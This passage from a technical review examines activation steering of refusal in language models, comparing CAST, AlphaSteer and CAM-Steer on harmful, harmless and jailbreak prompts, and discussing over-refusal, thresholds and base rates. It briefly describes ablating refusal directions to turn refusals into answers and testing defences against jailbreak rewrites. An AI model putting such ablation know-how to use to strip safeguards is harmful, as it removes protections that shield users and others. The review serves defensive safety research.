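The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human. Directions from unanswerable or unsupported requests produced statements that the task was impossible, and directions from safety prompts produced references to harm or the law. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of this pattern and found a small core of features shared by many categories, along with a larger set found in only one or a few. Adding an average of ten refusal-related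 features also increased refusal, while random sets of features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

Ablation gave a different result. In Gemma, removing the direction of any single category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, but removing one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories did so for 81%. (The paper also states that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

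A simple linear picture accounts for most of this. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, with all parts at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range of 0.4 to 0.6. Each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, so adding any of them strongly enough moves activations far along the shared part, while the specific part changes the style. Ablating one category's direction removes only half (0.71²) of a component along the shared part. Averaging 11 directions mostly cancels the specific parts, which raises the cosine with the shared part to 0.96, so ablating the average removes 92% of that component.

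On this account, very different interventions can work because each has some effect on the same shared component. The learned rotation's distant endpoint and Kim's nonlinear map may also affect it. One could test this for refusal-strengthening by ablating the shared direction at later layers while the learned intervention is active. If the added refusals disappeared, the intervention would be acting through the direction researchers already know.

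## Conditional steering of refusal

Interventions that strengthen refusal usually do so for both harmful and harmless prompts, as Joad and colleagues' 11 directions did in Gemma 2 9B. Conditional steering adds a gate so that only some prompts are steered.

### Why a shift reaches harmless prompts

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so it does not increase the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along the refusal direction is zero or more, the harmful prompts it wrongly answers lie between −3 and −1, and harmless prompts lie between −5 and −2. Adding 3 makes the model refuse all of those harmful prompts, but also every harmless prompt from −3 upwards. With a smaller shift, the model refuses fewer harmless prompts but answers more harmful ones. If the two groups separate cleanly along some other direction, a gate can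 use the component along that direction to apply the shift only to the harmful group.

Adaptive Angular Steering and Spherical Steering each use the same direction to decide whether to steer and to do the steering. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which suggests using a different direction for each purpose.

### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which produces refusals, and a condition vector c, which detects a type of prompt.

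The behaviour vector v is computed from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of typical openings, one from a refusal and one from a compliant answer. The activations are averaged over the opening and centred, and v is their first principal component at each layer. Because both sides of a pair contain the same instruction, v should carry little information about harm.

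For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories in the Sorry-Bench dataset, and paired each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca. They averaged activations over the whole prompt and again took the first principal component.

When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c, giving p = c(c·h)/(c·c), and computes the cosine similarity between h and p. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then p is (3, 0) and the score is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection flips along with it. The score is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first squash each coordinate of p with the tanh function, which changes small values very little.)

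The gate f equals 1 if the score is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The steered activation is

h′ = h + f·α·v

where α is the steering strength. CAST computes the score once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the reply.

A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the gate opens at layer 7 when the score is below 0.048, so harmful prompts are the ones less aligned with the "harmful" condition vector. This can happen because the researchers centred the data when they extracted this vector but not when they computed the score, so both classes can lie on the same side of zero, with harmless prompts farther from it.

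### Early results

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with v added to every prompt, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, all steered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, all steered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
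| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

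The gate removed nearly all the extra refusals of harmless prompts and kept most of the extra refusals of harmful ones. It worked even in NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had ablated its refusal direction and then trained it further.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. In Hermes 2 Pro, steering every prompt raised refusal of harmful prompts by 78.7 points and gated steering raised it by 64.0, so the gate probably opened for about 81% of harmful prompts. The same calculation gives 76–83% for the other models except Qwen 1.5 32B, where steering every prompt changed refusal too little to allow an estimate. For harmless prompts, it gives 0.3% to 7%, with Zephyr highest. The estimates assume that steering works equally well on prompts that open the gate and prompts that don't.

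The refusal rates are probably somewhat too high. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes ordinary words such as "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", which could easily appear in a reply that answers a harmful question.

The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the gate might have been detecting style. A second experiment reduces this problem by having a language model rewrite Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping sentence structure and length similar. Condition vectors built from these prompts still identified their own categories. Rules can combine these vectors, for example by opening the gate if a prompt matches either hate speech or legal opinions.

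Reversing the comparison applies steering to exactly the prompts it would otherwise skip. A model can then refuse everything except, for example, health questions. This also worked for four categories that were not used to build the vectors, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, and it generally worked better the more a category's prompts differed in meaning from the others.

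### A linear map that acts selectively

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a matrix. Their method changes an activation to

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix fitted to meet two goals. For benign prompts, Δh should be close to zero. For malicious prompts, it should be close to a refusal vector r. They computed r from malicious prompts alone, as the average activation of those the model refused minus that of those it answered, so r depends less on harmfulness than the usual difference in means does.

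The null space of the benign activations is the set of vectors at right angles to all of them. If every row of Δ lies in this null space, Δh is exactly zero for every benign prompt in the sample. But Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, and activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the benign activations almost certainly span the whole space, leaving only the zero vector in the null space. The researchers therefore rank directions by how strongly benign activations extend along them, and treat the weakest 60% as the null space. A projection P keeps only those directions. They then fit Δ by regularised least squares so that it maps the projected activations of 2,000 malicious prompts as close as possible to r.

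The target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, which simplifies the solution a great deal. The closed-form expression for Δ reduces to rwᵀ for a single vector w, so the intervention is

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

AlphaSteer therefore measures the activation along one direction, w, and moves it along another, r, much as Kim's map did after he retrained it to be linear. The prompt affects only how far the activation moves along r.

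For example, suppose two benign activations are (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0), a malicious one is (3, 2, 2), and r is (5, 0, 0). With w = (0, 0, 0.5), the score w·h is 0 for both benign activations and 1 for the malicious one. At λ = 1, the benign activations don't move and the malicious one moves to (8, 2, 2). A benign activation at (4, 1, 0.1) would move by only 0.25, but one at (3, 2, 1), whose third coordinate is half the malicious one's, would move by 2.5. The map is linear, and it is selective because malicious activations extend in a direction in which benign ones have almost no component.

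Sheng and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, each rewritten by seven jailbreak methods. Defence success is the percentage of these prompts that the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o. The utility score averages four benchmarks: compliance with safe questions that look unsafe (XSTest), general instruction following, and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | r added to every prompt | CAST | AlphaSteer |
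|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defence success | 48.0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 91.9 |
| | Utility | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Defence success | 20.6 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 97.3 |
| | Utility | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Defence success | 24.7 | 99.4 | 73.0 | 98.2 |
| | Utility | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

(For Llama, the published scores for the seven attacks average one to three points higher than the means given here.)

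Adding r on every prompt cut Llama's compliance on XSTest from 92% to 4%, while AlphaSteer left it at 91%. AlphaSteer's weakest result was 63% defence success in Llama against prompts written in cipher. Fine-tuning Llama on the same amount of data to refuse malicious prompts did worse than AlphaSteer, with 68.6% defence success and a utility score of 56.9.

CAST's low utility comes mostly from mathematics, where it scored zero on both sets in all three models. Sheng and colleagues suggest that its gate mistook the problems for malicious prompts, which is plausible. However, AlphaSteer's benign data included 900 mathematics prompts, and a CAST gate calibrated on similar prompts might have avoided the failure. The difference in results could therefore be due to the data rather than the method.

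### Risk scores by category

A prompt can involve several kinds of harm at once, such as privacy violations and fraud. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (September 2026) presents CAM-Steer, which estimates a risk score for each of seven harm categories and combines the scores. It uses 200 unsafe prompts per category and a shared set of 200 safe ones, all from the BeaverTails dataset.

For category k, let u and s be the average unsafe and safe activations, each scaled to length one, and let z be the current activation scaled the same way. The margin is m = z·u − z·s. The risk score w turns this into a number from 0 to 1:

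w = (m − a)/(b − a), cut off below 0 and above 1

Here a is the 95th percentile of the margin among safe calibration prompts, and b is the median margin among unsafe ones. About 5% of safe calibration prompts therefore get a nonzero risk score in any one category, and half of the unsafe ones get the full score.

Each category also has a direction from its unsafe average to the safe average, and a maximum angle. The method takes the part of each direction at right angles to z, scales it to length one, and adds these parts up in proportion to their risk scores. The sum, scaled to length one, is the steering direction g. The angle θ is the largest risk score times the risk-weighted average of the maximum angles. If privacy has a risk of 0.8 and a maximum of 30°, and fraud has a risk of 0.4 and a maximum of 45°, the weighted average is 35° and θ is 28°. The activation then moves to

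h′ = ‖h‖(z cos θ + g sin θ)

which keeps the norm. CAM-Steer applies this once, to the last prompt token at one layer. If every risk score is zero, nothing changes.

The sample replies include plain refusals, even though these directions run opposite to the usual refusal direction and so should make harmful prompts look harmless and the model more willing to answer. Part of the reason may be that the safe set contains harmful questions that received safe answers, since the researchers selected records by their safety labels and then fed only the prompts to the model. The size of the rotation may also contribute. The maximum angles are 22.5–45° in Llama 3.1 8B but 120–150° in Qwen3 8B, and a 150° rotation leaves the activation pointing mostly opposite to its original direction, with a cosine of −0.87. Reversing the directions would be a simple check.

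GPT-4.1-mini classified replies to 1,400 harmful prompts, 200 per category, as safe or unsafe. CAM-Steer raised the defence success rate from 86.4% to 93.8% in Qwen3 8B, from 72.4% to 92.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 94.4% to 97.5% in Gemma 2 9B. The best of the nine other steering methods reached 90.7%, 87.1% and 97.3%, respectively. On 628 prompts that each involved two to five categories, CAM-Steer raised the rates, in the same order, from 83.3% to 88.9%, from 76.1% to 87.7%, and from 95.7% to 97.0%.

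The benign tests covered mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and the safe questions in XSTest. Steering activated on none of these prompts in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma. Scores stayed the same or rose slightly, even in Gemma, because most of the unnecessary rotations were small. On XSTest, Llama scored 94.5% without steering, 96.0% with CAM-Steer and 85.0% with plain addition.

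### Rotation against matched addition

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* also compares the rotation with three additive updates that use the same risk scores and direction g. The table gives each update's defence success and the angle by which it turns an activation at θ = 30° and θ = 150°.

| Update | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Turn at θ = 30° | Turn at θ = 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
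| Rotation by θ | 93.8 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 30° | 150° |
| Add ‖h‖ sin θ along g | 87.4 | 83.6 | 95.9 | 27° | 27° |
| Same, then restore the norm | 88.0 | 85.9 | 96.6 | 27° | 27° |
| Add 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2) along g | 92.2 | 90.4 | 97.1 | 27° | 63° |

The last update moves the activation exactly as far as the rotation does, and rotation then leads by only 0.4 to 2.4 points. With 1,400 prompts per model, the standard error of such a difference is about one point in Llama if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The paper interprets the remaining lead as support for the spherical update itself, but moving the activation the same distance does not turn it by the same angle. Adding a vector at right angles to h always turns it by less than 90°. In Qwen, where the rotations can reach 150°, the larger turn could account for the whole lead.

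The middle two updates turn each activation by the same angle and differ only in the length of the resulting activation. Restoring the norm raised defence success by 0.6 to 2.3 points, so it may help refusal a little, though the smaller gains are within sampling error.

The Llama results are harder to explain. Llama's angles never exceed 45°, and in that range the distance-matched update adds a vector at most 8% longer than the simple additive update, yet defence success was 6.8 points higher. Either refusal is very sensitive to steering strength at that point, or something other than geometry differed between the runs. Rotation's lead is smaller than this unexplained difference, so that lead is weak evidence that rotation itself matters.

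### Base rates and thresholds

These tests use similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but in ordinary use most prompts are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the gate triggers steering for 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. It would trigger steering for 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the steered prompts would be harmless. In a test with 5,000 prompts of each kind, the same gate would trigger steering for 4,750 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the steered prompts would be harmless.

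To keep harmless prompts to a tenth of those steered, the gate could open for at most about one harmless prompt in 940. None of the tests here is large enough to measure a rate that low. In Lee and colleagues' test of 500 harmless prompts, one extra refusal changes the rate by 0.2 percentage points, the whole difference in Qwen 1.5 32B. The gate in the example still leaves 98% of harmless prompts alone. How much the other 2% matter depends on what steering does to them. CAST applies its full strength to every prompt it steers, whereas AlphaSteer and CAM-Steer steer borderline prompts less strongly.

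The base rate also affects the choice of threshold. CAST's grid search maximises the F1 score on calibration data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful prompts steered, FP the number of harmless prompts steered and FN the number of harmful prompts missed. The gate in the example has an F1 score of 0.96 on balanced data but 0.48 when 1% of prompts are harmful. A threshold chosen on balanced data will generally trigger steering too easily when harmful prompts are this rare.

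CAM-Steer can wrongly steer a safe prompt in any of seven categories. If 5% of safe prompts exceed the boundary in each category, the share exceeding at least one would be 30% if the categories were independent and 5% if the same prompts exceeded all seven. The rates measured on benign benchmarks were lower in two of the three models, probably because mathematics and coding questions are further from harmful prompts than the safe prompts in BeaverTails are.

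Thresholds do not carry over between models. Effective thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr, and three of the seven models needed steering to be applied below the threshold instead of above it. Lee and colleagues call their method highly sensitive to these settings.

Even within one model, a small error in the threshold or the scores can open the gate for many more harmless prompts. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, centred on 0.03 for harmful prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones, and the gate opens below 0.05. It then opens for 97.7% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.06 opens it for almost all of the remaining harmful prompts, but also for 15.9% of harmless ones, or about 1,570 of the 9,900. The result would be the same if the threshold stayed at 0.05 and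 an unfamiliar kind of prompt lowered every score by 0.01.

### Prompts unlike the calibration data

Prompt length could cause such a shift. Lee and colleagues note that averaging activations over a whole prompt may introduce length-related biases. Language, subject and format could have similar effects, as CAST's failure on mathematics suggests. AlphaSteer has an equivalent weakness because its null space is computed from a sample of benign prompts. A harmless prompt in a format missing from that sample could have a component along w and receive part of the refusal vector. The mathematics tests do not cover this case, because the benign sample also contained mathematics.

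Gates can fail on harmful prompts when the attack is unfamiliar. A gate is a probe whose output controls steering, and Kirch and colleagues found that probes often failed on jailbreak methods held out of training. AlphaSteer did well in its own tests against seven attack methods, all of them excluded from its training data. But the test questions came from AdvBench, as did many of its malicious training prompts, so the subjects were familiar.

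Later tests of both methods gave much worse results. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* reports that on 700 jailbreak prompts in Qwen3 8B, CAST lowered defence success from 76.1% to 67.9% and AlphaSteer lowered it to 62.1%. On prompts with several categories of harm, CAST also lowered it from 76.1% to 58.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, though it helped in Qwen3 and Gemma on the main test. Steering itself must have made some replies worse, because the scores would not have changed if the gate had never opened. Some of these replies may have been incoherent, since the paper's case studies count a malformed reply as a failure.

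CAM-Steer raised defence success on the same jailbreak prompts to 82.0%, but it used directions built for each of the seven attack families in the test. On seven categories of harm it had not modelled, it raised defence success in Qwen3 only from 94.1% to 95.6%. The results do not show how any of these methods would handle an attack unlike anything in its data.

### What the gates exploit

All three methods rely on differences that a linear score can detect. A threshold on one direction divides activations into two regions, and CAST adds a vector in only one of them. The combined map is piecewise and therefore nonlinear, but it works whenever a flat boundary separates the prompts. (CAST's score ignores sign, so its gate can in principle have two boundaries, one on each side of zero, but only one matters if both classes lie on the same side.) AlphaSteer uses no threshold and gets its selectivity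 from an entirely linear map. The accuracy of linear probes had already shown that much of the necessary information is linearly available.

CAM-Steer comes closest to using a curved boundary. It computes a margin for each of seven categories as a linear function of the normalised activation, and leaves a prompt unsteered only if all seven margins are low. Together, these flat boundaries enclose a region with corners, which can approximate a curved one. Replacing the seven detectors and directions with one of each lowered defence success by 5.8 points in Qwen, 4.8 in Llama and 1.3 in Gemma. These drops are consistent with a boundary that one hyperplane cannot match, but they could also come from removing the separate steering directions or from using a single detector that was not a fitted linear probe.

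Sheng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing AlphaSteer's linear map with a two-layer neural network. In Llama, defence success was 93.4% with the network and 91.9% with the linear map. They still preferred the linear map and suspected that the network had overfitted. If harmful prompts lay behind a strongly curved boundary, the network should have had a larger advantage. A cleaner test would hold the refusal vector and its strength constant, fit linear and nonlinear gates to the same prompts, and compare them on new kinds of harmful and harmless requests at the same false-alarm rate.
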